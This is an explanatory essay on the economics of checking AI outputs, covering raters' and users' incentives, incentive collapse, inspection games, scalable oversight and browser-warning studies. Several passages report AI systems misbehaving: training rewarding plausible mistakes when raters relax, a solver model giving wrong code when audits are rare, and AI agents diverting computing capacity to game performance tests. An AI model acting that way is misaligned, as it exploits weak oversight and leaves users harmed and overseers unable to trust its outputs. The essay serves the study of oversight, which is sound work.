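# Designing AI oversight for checkers who have little reason to check

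## Who checks what an AI says, and what does checking involve?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes give false answers, and a false answer usually reads just like a true one, so somebody has to decide whether to accept it. A *checker* is any person or program that makes this decision. Most often the checker is whoever asked the question.

Many people are in a position to check what an AI says. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots, about four in ten use them to search for information, and six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Companies also pay people to check AI outputs, volunteers do it without pay, and doctors, lawyers and editors do it as part of their work. Most of these people gain little from checking well, which is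 a problem for anyone whose system relies on them.

### One check, step by step

Suppose a man who takes ramipril, a common tablet for high blood pressure, asks an AI assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the assistant says yes. This is bad advice because, according to Patient.info's *Can I take Ramipril and Ibuprofen together?*, the combination significantly raises the risk of sudden kidney failure, even more so for anyone who also takes a diuretic. To catch the mistake, he has to notice that the answer needs checking, find evidence, compare it with the answer, and act on what he learns.

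Noticing that a claim needs checking takes almost no time, but nothing prompts a reader to do it. Checking every checkable claim isn't practical either, because there are too many. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a finding that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Some answers also become false over time. Landlords in England lost the power to start "no fault" evictions on 1 May 2026 (UK government, *Renters’ Rights Act overview for tenants*), so the same description of the old rule was accurate in April and false in May.

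Finding evidence takes a few minutes of searching and some judgment about which pages to trust. Comparing an AI's answer with the evidence is harder than it sounds. In *Taking ramipril with other medicines and herbal supplements*, Britain's NHS asks patients to tell their doctor if they take anti-inflammatory painkillers "such as ibuprofen, indometacin or aspirin", but adds that a daily 75mg aspirin is safe. A hurried reader could easily apply that exception to ibuprofen. The list is also incomplete, and patients have to check the leaflet in the packet for the full one.

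Then he has to act on it by ringing the surgery, waiting for a call back, and putting up with the back pain in the meantime. This can be more of a burden than all the earlier steps, but if he reads the warning and takes the tablet anyway, the check was wasted.

The *verification cost* of an output is the time, effort and money needed to find out whether it is right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of it. Google DeepMind researchers recruited 475 people online to judge single sentences from Gemini's answers, with full access to the web. The task was to split each sentence into its separate claims, look for evidence on each, and call the sentence accurate only if every claim held up. Participants judged 25.2 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, and agreed with trained fact-checkers 75.1% of the time. In a later wave, more practised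 raters from the same pool reached 82.7% agreement without AI help. Raters in that wave averaged 13 sentences an hour across assisted and unassisted work. Because they were both more practised and slower, it is unclear how much each factor contributed to the gain.

Even at the quicker pace of 2.4 minutes per sentence, checking a twenty-sentence answer would take 48 minutes. The 2.4 minutes don't cover all of an ordinary check, because the researchers had already picked the sentence for each participant to doubt, and nobody had to act on the verdict.

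### Four kinds of checker

Checking takes the **end user** time and attention, and its only benefit to them is protection against a possible mistake. An undetected error usually harms the user or someone in their care, which gives them a reason to check, but that reason competes with their reason for asking an AI. In a March poll by KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, 65% of those who had used AI for health information said a major reason was wanting quick or immediate information or support, and 19% said they could not afford to see a provider. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* quotes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and lacks the time to see a doctor about things that feel minor. For these users, the most reliable check is to ask a doctor, which takes the time or money they were trying to save.

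KFF found that 58% of people who used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. This figure is not a rate of checking, since some of them were preparing for a visit they would have made anyway.

The **paid rater** scores or labels AI outputs for a wage. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that US raters working on Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic earn $16 to $21 an hour, and a job advert, *AI Evaluators for Gemini (US only)*, offers $20. Raters on a flat hourly rate earn the same however carefully they work. If they miss an error, it reaches users they will never meet, and they may never hear about it.

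Careful checking can be impossible under a deadline, as well as unrewarded. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten such raters for a September 2025 Guardian article, which the blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces in part. One rater said the time allowed for reading, fact-checking and rating a response of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. Checking every sentence at the pace of the DeepMind participants would take an hour, assuming twenty words per sentence. According to Futurism, Google says such ratings help measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models.

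**Volunteers** include Wikipedia editors and contributors to Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. A thorough check can take up a free evening. Volunteers get the satisfaction of correcting something and perhaps some standing among their peers, while readers bear the harm if an error gets through. Unlike a rater with a queue or a patient with a sore back, a volunteer can skip a tedious claim and check a more interesting one.

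Of the four, the **professional with a duty to check** is paid the most per hour and has the strongest reasons to check. A doctor who acts on a wrong AI prediction harms a patient and may face a complaint, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. Checking is part of the doctor's paid work, but the doctor has to fit it in with everything else that day.

People responsible for checking an AI's output do not always check it. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes clinicians who in 2025 unconditionally trusted the predictions of a "digital twin", a computer model used in healthcare, some of which the paper's team knew to be wrong. In biomedical publishing, Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports on a letter in The Lancet that identified more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 2.5 million papers from 2023 to early 2026. That is at most one paper in about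 600, so the failure is rare. But looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks to do, and authors, reviewers and editors all had the chance to do it. Some of the authors may have been committing fraud and had no wish to check, but that would not explain why reviewers and editors missed the fabricated references.

### Why the checker is so often a layperson

A *layperson* here is a checker without expertise in the subject of the output. A pharmacist would spot the ibuprofen mistake immediately, but a pharmacist's time costs more than a rater's, and the next answer may concern eviction law. Matching every answer to a suitable specialist would require many specialists, most of them idle most of the time. Companies have found it simpler to hire generalists and send them everything. OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*, drawing on a 2023 Bloomberg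 investigation, describes raters without specific expertise who assessed answers on medication doses and state laws, some of them under three-minute deadlines. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024 Google told contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their field, which earlier guidelines had allowed.

It is also hard to hire checkers who would be harmed by a wrong answer. When a rater scores an answer about the blood pressure drug ramipril, nobody involved knows the patient whom a similar answer will mislead next month. That patient may or may not check the answer, and the developer pays nothing either way. Users have a stake in the answer but usually lack expertise, since people tend to ask about what they don't know. A generalist rater typically has neither.

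Better checkers exist, and developers use them where quality matters enough. Jain and colleagues recruited their ordinary participants from a pool screened for general competence but not tested for fact-checking skill. To produce the reference verdicts used to score everyone else, they had three trained fact-checkers judge each sentence. They did this for 1,918 sentences, but nobody could afford to do it for everything a popular chatbot writes in a day.

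### What the judgments are for

Some checks protect one reader from one answer, while others shape the AI system itself through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Usually, a developer shows raters two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The raters' choices are this procedure's only source of information about which answers are true. If raters prefer a wrong answer about ibuprofen because it is clear and friendly, training moves the assistant towards answers that are clear and friendly but wrong. Jain and colleagues make the general point that the method depends on people judging outputs accurately, and that unreliable feedback risks rewarding behaviour that only looks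 good.

*Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let weaker or busier overseers supervise stronger AI systems, usually with help from AI. In one method, an AI critic points out flaws in an output to the overseer. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. Some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also mean spreading oversight over a large number of outputs. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the usual motive for these methods in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level, and they expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability between system and overseer widens, until people can't do it without help from AI.

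### Unable, or unwilling

That argument is mostly about *inability*, where the overseer tries but cannot tell a good output from a bad one. Shah and colleagues also mention the scale and speed of machines, which would strain even a competent overseer, but their argument rests mainly on the gap in capability. *Unwillingness* is a different failure, where the checker could find out whether the output is right with manageable effort but does not. The man with the sore back can read a page on the NHS website. If he takes the ibuprofen without looking, a better method for judging superhuman arguments would not help him.

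Someone who cannot check what an AI says needs knowledge, tools or a simpler question. If the person is unwilling to check, the designer can make checking take less effort or give them a better reason to do it. If neither works, the designer needs a system that depends less on that person.

An experiment by Yazan and colleagues found both failures. They gave 199 paid participants six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could open a web search with one click or use any other source, and they earned a bonus of £0.10 for each correct answer. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted a source other than AI on all six questions, 63 did so on none, and only 54 did so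 on some but not all.

Those 63 had the means to check. Only 13% of all participants consulted nothing, so some of the 63 questioned the chatbot further or asked another AI. The researchers had removed people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, so the sample was more careful than everyone who signed up. Trust in chatbots made people less likely to look elsewhere, and believing that the question was hard for the chatbot made them more likely to. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference, so people were not noticing the answers that needed a check.

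Participants who made more effort to check did not do much better, though. Visiting more ordinary web pages had no detectable effect on accuracy. The researchers had written most of the questions so that search results would conflict or answer only part of the question, and many participants who looked could not make sense of the evidence. Consulting additional AI sources, however, was associated with higher accuracy.

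*Diligence* is the effort a checker spends, as distinct from the checker's ability. *Overreliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong. The standard definition, given in *Show me the evidence* (2026), also includes handing a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate. The paper gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Some researchers make lack of effort part of the definition. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which sorts reports of AI incidents, counts a case as overreliance if people trusted a system without adequate verification, but not if the system merely made an error.

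The narrower definition of overreliance, accepting a wrong output, separates effort from outcome. Under this definition, a person who spends an hour on a hard question and is still fooled has overrelied, while a person who accepts every answer unread has not, as long as the answers are right. A count of accepted errors therefore cannot tell a designer whether people failed to check or checked and missed the error. Telling these apart requires observing the effort itself. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the extra work that AI tools demand of their users, does this with two survey questions about whether people verify outputs and how many sources they consult when they do.

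## When is checking worth a person's while?

A check costs the checker something every time. It pays off only if the output is wrong, the checker catches the mistake, and the mistake would have cost that person something. Put as a rule, a person has reason to check when

*error probability × chance of catching the error × loss the checker would bear > cost of the check*

Suppose the caretaker of a block of flats asks an AI assistant which pump fits a broken dishwasher. Looking up the part number takes a few minutes of the caretaker's time, worth $2, and catches 80% of wrong answers. A wrong pump wastes $40. If the caretaker bears the whole loss, checking a wrong answer saves 0.8 × $40 = $32 on average, so checking is worthwhile once the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 2/32, or 6.25%. If the landlord absorbs $30 of the loss and the caretaker only $10, the threshold rises to 2/8, or 25%. At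 an error rate of 15%, a $2 check would save the two of them $4.80 on average, but only $1.20 of that would go to the caretaker, who would end up $0.80 worse off.

A rater on a flat hourly wage bears none of the loss from a missed error, so checking isn't worth the effort to them, however often the assistant is wrong. The man with the sore back would bear that loss himself. If he values his kidneys at even $50,000, it is worth spending $2 of his time to look up ibuprofen even if the chance that the assistant is wrong is only one in 20,000. If he still doesn't look, he probably thinks the assistant is certain to be right, or doesn't know that his kidneys are at risk.

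People can act only on their own estimates of the error rate and the loss. Yazan and colleagues' participants looked elsewhere more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but no more often when the chatbot was actually wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the same point to employees, whose effort depends on what they believe the AI can do. If they misjudge its abilities, a more capable AI may not lead to better joint work.

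### Testing the rule with mazes

Earlier experiments had mostly found that showing people an AI's explanation did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed fixed habits of mind. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggested instead that following an explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task, so it saved the checker no work. They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online.

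Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits, only one of them real, and a simulated AI's suggestion, which was usually wrong on one maze in five. The researchers varied how much effort checking took by changing the form of the explanation and the size of the maze, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. They varied the benefit of checking by changing the bonus for a right answer. They measured how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

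With no explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. Drawing the AI's proposed route on the maze made no detectable difference on small or medium mazes, though the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. It did reduce overreliance on the largest mazes, where finding a route by eye is slow. A written list of the same route's turns was no better than no explanation. In the version that made errors most obvious, the line turned blue where the AI's route passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

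One study tested the benefit side by paying 114 people a bonus for each large maze they solved, 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the AI when the bonus was higher. The AI was wrong on roughly a quarter of these mazes, so a check that always led to the right exit added about a quarter of a cent to the expected bonus when the bonus was 1 cent, and about 12 cents when it was 50. At the studies' base pay of $12 an hour, people earned a quarter of a cent in less than a second and 12 cents in more than half a minute.

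The last study measured how much pay participants would give up for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze without an explanation, or fewer for solving it with one. They gave up about 19 credits (roughly two cents) more for a drawn route than for written directions.

These results support the rule, but money alone can't explain them. Clearer explanations reduced overreliance in the first three studies, even though most participants had no bonus at stake and therefore no financial reason to check. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to be right.

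The mazes also made checking unusually conclusive. A wrong route always went through a wall, so anyone who followed it to the end would find the mistake. People checking the conflicting search results in Yazan and colleagues' experiment could not be that certain. The finding about difficulty has support outside the maze, though. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites experiments and workplace studies in which people relied more heavily on AI for harder, less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate.

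### Paying for checks when errors are rare

By the same rule, people have less reason to check an AI system as it improves. If the pump assistant's error rate fell from 15% to 1%, even a caretaker who bore the full $40 would do better to order whatever it named without checking. That is fine if a mistake costs only a pump, but it is a problem for an employer who needs someone to catch rare, expensive errors and has to pay people to stay alert for them.

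Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analysed this problem in 2025 and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). *Incentive collapse* means that as AI errors become rare, pay based on accuracy must grow without limit to sustain effort.

A simple case shows why. An AI drafts each output and is wrong with probability *p*. A rater reviews the draft and, if it contains an error, catches it with probability *e*, which also measures the rater's effort. Effort costs the rater *e*²/2, so each extra bit of care is harder than the last. The employer pays *R* for every correct output. An output ends up correct if the AI was right or the rater caught the error, which has probability 1 − *p* + *pe*. The rater's expected gain is therefore

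*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

A checker's expected reward, minus the burden of checking, is highest at an effort of *e* = *pR*, where *p* is the AI's error rate and *R* is the reward for catching an error. Beyond that point, more effort adds more burden than reward. To get an effort of 0.5, enough to catch half the errors, the employer has to set *R* at 5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and at 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

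| AI error rate | Rater's effort if *R* is 5 | Errors left per 1,000 outputs if *R* is 5 | *R* needed for an effort of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 50 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 9.5 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 1 | 500 |

The employer pays *R* for every correct output, most of which the AI got right unaided. At a 10% error rate and an effort of 0.5, pay averages 4.75 per output and the rater catches one error in every 20 outputs, so each catch costs 95. At a 1% error rate, each catch costs 9,950.

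With *R* fixed at 5, a better AI can make the final output worse. When the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, the errors that get through rise from 0 to 50 per 1,000, because the rater makes half the effort. At an error rate of 1%, only 9.5 per 1,000 get through, although the rater is barely checking. Incentive collapse therefore matters most where each remaining error does serious harm, as in medicine.

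The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarising Bastani and Cachon's research for managers, lists three ways a rational firm might respond. The firm could limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

A cleverer pay scheme does not remove the problem. Yin and colleagues proved that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. They also showed that under any scheme that pays more for more correct outputs, the minimum payment for a rater who cares only about average earnings grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*. Such schemes include random spot checks, bonuses for agreeing with other raters, and *gold questions*, which are test items with known answers. The logarithm grows much more slowly, doubling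 when the error rate falls from 10% to 1% while 1/*p* grows tenfold, but it has no upper limit.

When the AI is nearly always right, careful and careless raters have almost the same record. If the AI errs on 1% of outputs, a rater who accepts every output without checking gets 99 out of 100 right on average, and one who catches half the errors gets 99.5. An employer who sees only scores can hardly tell them apart. Yin and colleagues propose planting wrong suggestions among the tasks and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI itself errs.

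### What could prevent the collapse

Yin and colleagues assume that raters are rational and know the AI's error rate, that the employer cannot observe effort, and that pay depends only on accuracy. An employer who can observe effort, for instance by recording which pages a rater opens, could pay raters directly for checking. The employer would still have to work out whether the rater had read the pages.

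Professional pride could also help, depending on what the rater takes pride in. Pride in catching errors works like a larger *R*, so its effect shrinks as the AI makes fewer errors. If the rater instead takes pride in being thorough, and this is worth *k* per unit of effort, the best choice becomes *e* = *pR* + *k*, where *k* remains even when the AI is almost never wrong. The maze participants who checked for no bonus may have had a motive like this. However, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns managers that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

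Raters need a smaller reward to keep checking when an AI's errors are predictable. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time overall, but all its errors fall within a recognisable 5% of tasks, such as those involving handwritten forms. Within that group the error rate is 20%, and a reward of 2.5 is enough to sustain an effort of 0.5. The rater can ignore the other tasks. The Wharton summary recommends an AI with known strengths and weaknesses over one that is uniformly reliable.

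Yin and colleagues also assume that pay never falls below zero, which is important. Suppose the employer could fine the rater 50 for each wrong output instead of paying 50 for each correct one. At a 1% error rate, the rater would still choose an effort of 0.5, but the fines would average only 0.25 per output. A flat fee of 0.375 would cover both the fines and the effort. But an online rater earning 0.375 per output could not afford a fine of 50, and few would accept the job. Doctors and lawyers already face something similar, because they can be liable for mistakes that cost far more than their fee.

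### When the producer can be careless too

So far we have assumed a constant error rate, but a producer who expects nobody to check may take less care. Suppose a contractor writes reports for a client and can save $3 by not proofreading a report, which will then contain an error. If the client catches the error, the platform that connects them charges the contractor a $10 penalty. As with the caretaker, each check costs the client $2 and has an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one, and a missed error costs the client $40.

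If the contractor skipped proofreading on more than 6.25% of reports, the client would gain by checking them all. Skipping would then cost the contractor $8 in expected penalties to save $3, so the contractor would stop. But if every report were clean, the client would stop checking and skipping would pay again. Economists call this an *inspection game*. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that it has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In that equilibrium both sides act partly at random. Here the contractor skips proofreading on 6.25% of reports and the client checks 37.5% of all reports. At those rates, each side does equally well with either choice.

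If the platform raises the penalty to $30, the client checks less, because checking 12.5% of reports is now enough to make skipping unprofitable on average. The error rate stays at 6.25%, because the client is still indifferent between checking and not checking at that rate. Changing the client's own payoffs does change the error rate. If a check costs $1 instead of $2, the error rate falls to about 3%, and if the client bears only $10 of each loss, it rises to 25%.

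Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this result the "paradox of penalties" in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. Laboratory evidence supports only part of it. They cite experiments in which harsher punishment reduced inspection but also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found that fines deterred rule-breaking, but standard theory predicted this in their version of the game, so their result doesn't contradict the paradox. In theory, a fine can reduce errors if, for example, the inspector keeps it, because catching an error then pays more. If the client received the $30 penalty, the equilibrium error rate would fall from 6.25% to about 3.6%.

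The paradox also depends on the client being free to stop checking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections and shows that if the inspector can commit to a strategy in advance, the other side complies while inspections remain. In the example, if the client were bound to check 13% of reports, the $30 penalty would make skipping a losing choice. With such a commitment, harsher penalties are useful because less checking is needed. A bored person may find the commitment hard to keep, but it is easy to keep with software that selects reports at random.

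### Does the game describe a trained AI model?

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to two AI models, a "solver" that produces answers and an "auditor" that decides whether to challenge them. At equilibrium, the solver's rate of good answers is

(*reward for a catch* − *cost of an audit*) / (*reward for a catch* + *penalty for a false alarm*)

The solver's error rate depends on what the auditor gains from a catch, pays for an audit and loses for a false alarm. If a catch is worth $32, an audit costs $2 and false alarms carry no penalty, the solver gives good answers 93.75% of the time, so its error rate is 6.25%, the same as the contractor's. The solver's own rewards and punishments affect only how often the auditor audits.

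The game reasonably describes a model in training if the checker's effort responds to the model's behaviour, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour "incentivized" only if training makes it more likely. If raters relax as a model improves, training may start to reward plausible mistakes that more careful raters would have rejected.

The game does not describe a chatbot whose training has finished. More checking by users won't make the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen more careful unless their reactions feed into later training. The game also doesn't describe errors that come from a lack of ability, because the threat of an audit doesn't make a model more capable.

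Even during training, the two models may not settle at the equilibrium. Training changes a model in small steps, and Agarwal and colleagues note that two models learning against each other can cycle. Adjusting the models may also never produce some combinations of behaviour. They therefore propose changing the rewards as training proceeds.

To test this, they trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could respond with a test meant to make the program fail. After each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, based on how well earlier choices had worked. The share of the solver's responses that contained wrong code, counting declined answers as responses, fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while three comparison runs with fixed rewards ended at around 60%. On a separate set of programming problems, the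 adaptive method produced less wrong code than a simple fixed reward (56.8% against 84.0%), but it solved fewer problems because it declined to answer much more often. Each method had only one training run, so this is early evidence that adaptive rewards can help.

### Do private parties buy too little verification?

The caretaker skipped a check that would have been worthwhile for the caretaker and landlord together. Huang and colleagues model the same conflict between a worker and an institution. The worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how carefully to check the AI's result. After catching an error, the worker has to redo the task and may still get it wrong, so catching the error is worth less than the full loss it would have caused.

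In the paper's illustrative figures, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Suppose doing the task by hand takes 3 units of effort, and the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. Using the AI without checking saves the worker those 3 units and loses 1.4 on average from extra failures, so it is the rational choice. The institution loses 2.6 units from the extra failures and gains only 0.9 from the saved effort, because it bears just 30% of the burden of effort.

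The model also predicts sudden changes in behaviour. For any given level of checking, the worker does best by giving the AI either all such tasks or none. A slight change in the worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can therefore move the worker from doing every task by hand to giving them all to the AI. An employer watching for a gradual decline in care could miss the change until it had already happened.

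A firm can also be in the caretaker's position if other people bear most of the harm from its unverified AI work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model firms that each bear a fraction of this harm. A firm adds verification until any more would cost more than the firm's share of the harm it prevents. If that share is less than all of the harm, the firm verifies less than would be best for society, and as the share approaches zero, verification almost disappears. They suggest strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay for the harm. The conclusion that firms verify too little follows directly from the assumption that they escape part of the loss, so its practical importance depends on how much they escape.

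*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the same argument about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Designing valid tests and keeping them up to date requires scarce experts. The whole field benefits from these tests, but their producers capture only part of the value and so invest too little.

Firms can also buy too much verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026, Bank for International Settlements) considers owners whose AI agents may divert computing capacity to tasks such as gaming a performance test. The owners lose that capacity, so they have a direct reason to verify. But when all firms verify more, they produce more, compete for workers and push up wages, so each owner earns a smaller return than expected. If AI misbehaviour posed no danger outside the firm, a small coordinated cut in verification would make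 people better off. Once Pinter adds a shared risk that grows with misbehaviour, extra verification may or may not be worthwhile overall. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification still helps, because it reduces the risk without reducing useful production.

Competition for repeat customers might also encourage checking. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models companies that buy answers from AI developers, check them at their own expense and resell them. Customers can't see how much checking a company does. Companies do none if each customer buys only once, but the prospect of losing future income can make checking worthwhile if customers stay until they get a false answer. Companies check more when a larger share of their customers have a lot to lose, as in law and medicine, and they charge more to cover the cost.

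The company's incentive to check depends on customers finding out that an answer was false. Iyidogan and Ozkes assume they always do. That is plausible for a wrong dishwasher pump but much less plausible for medical advice, because a patient may never connect a later illness with something a chatbot said. In that case the company keeps the customer and loses nothing by skipping the check.

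## What do users do when software asks them to check?

Long before chatbots existed, web browsers were showing ordinary people safety warnings and letting them decide whether to continue. Researchers have counted millions of these decisions, and now have similar counts for AI search summaries and AI coding tools.

### Is it lazy to ignore security advice?

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignored security warnings and chose weak passwords were making a sensible choice, because the effort of following the advice would outweigh the benefit. Security experts had often attributed this behavior to laziness.

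One of Herley's examples was phishing, in which a fake email or website tricks people into handing over passwords. Phishing cost Americans about $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents is less than three minutes' pay, so advice on spotting fake web addresses was worth following only if it took less than three minutes a year. If all 180 million adults spent a minute a day on it, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, more than 250 times the losses.

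Herley's figure of 33 cents leaves out the time victims spend dealing with the fraud, but including it would change little. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, so if each victim lost ten hours, the average would be about two minutes per user per year. Banks also usually refunded stolen money, so users themselves lost even less, and their own loss is what matters when they decide whether a check is worth doing.

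Experts tend to describe the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens. If 0.37% of users fall victim to phishing, the harm to each victim is about 270 times the average harm per user.

But an average loss of 33 cents is a poor guide for people with much more to lose, such as a Syrian dissident who clicks through a warning while someone is intercepting their traffic. Browsers show certificate warnings when they can't confirm that they have a private connection to the real site. Someone may be intercepting the traffic, but more often the site's owner has let a certificate expire or set it up wrongly. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone and concluded that practically all of them were false alarms. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, later reported real cases. Syrians saw certificate warnings when their telecom ministry allegedly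 attacked Facebook users, and similar warnings appeared during attacks on Chinese users of Google and GitHub.

### How often people heed browser warnings

In early laboratory studies, most people clicked through certificate warnings, while the results for phishing warnings varied widely with the design. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, looked instead at what people did on their own computers. They used reports that Firefox and Chrome sent back from users who shared their data, covering more than 25 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. This is how often people clicked through to the site anyway:

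| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings. Both browsers based these warnings on the same Google list of dangerous sites, which very rarely produced false alarms. People more often ignored certificate warnings, which were much less reliable. This fits Herley's view that users have a fair idea of which warnings matter.

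Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, a gap that reliability doesn't explain. Part of the gap arose because Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a person who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. This person would click through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%). So a click-through rate depends on how often the software shows warnings as well as on how careful people are.

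Asking too often may also make people less careful. Chrome users clicked through the most common kind of certificate error 82% of the time, typically in under two seconds. They saw errors for expired certificates about a third as often, took about a second longer on them, and clicked through 57% of the time. They clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of all certificate warnings.

People respond less to something the more often it is repeated. Psychologists call this *habituation*, and it starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a person saw the same warning, and kept falling after that.

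*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment that followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about what each app could access. By the end, people heeded the warnings much less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports a 20% improvement from small changes in appearance. Such changes help people notice a warning, but people still have to work out whether it applies to them.

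### Obeying a warning without understanding it

To help people understand Chrome's certificate warning and make an informed choice, Felt and colleagues, most of them at Google, replaced its technical wording with a short message that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit cards. Then they surveyed people about the old and new wording. One question asked what might happen if you ignored the warning while checking your email. The two possible answers were that a hacker might read your email (correct) or that your computer might get malware. Of those who saw the new wording, 49% chose correctly, compared with 38% for the old, but random guessing would get about 50%.

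Getting people to obey the warning was much easier. In the summer of 2014 the researchers showed users of pre-release Chrome different versions of it, each more than 4,000 times. With the old wording and layout, people turned back 30.9% of the time. New wording alone raised this to only 32.1%, but new wording with a new layout raised it to 58.3%. The new layout had a bright blue button for leaving the site, and users had to click "Advanced" to find the link for continuing.

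Google then released the new warning to everyone. The share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, so the design's novelty can't have been the main reason for the increase.

Felt and colleagues didn't know which warnings came from real attacks, so they couldn't tell whether people had become better at recognising attacks. Most of the extra people who turned back were probably just following the blue button. That is a good result if turning back does little harm, as when someone can read the page the next day instead. But a similar button for rejecting an AI's answers would lead people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

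### Training people to spot fake emails

Many employers try to improve their staff's judgment by sending them fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a training page that explains what they should have noticed. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health.

The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups, and they received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked a link saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw training. The training was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and it either gave general advice or explained the email that had fooled them.

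Employees in the training groups clicked, on average, only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had just completed the organisation's required annual security training did no better than those who had last done it a year before.

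The average may understate what the training could do, because employees saw it only after clicking a bad link, and many never clicked one. But most of those who saw the training didn't read it. More than half of the visits to a training page lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed the training only 24% of the time. Volunteers in earlier laboratory studies, which had more encouraging results, often spent several minutes on the training.

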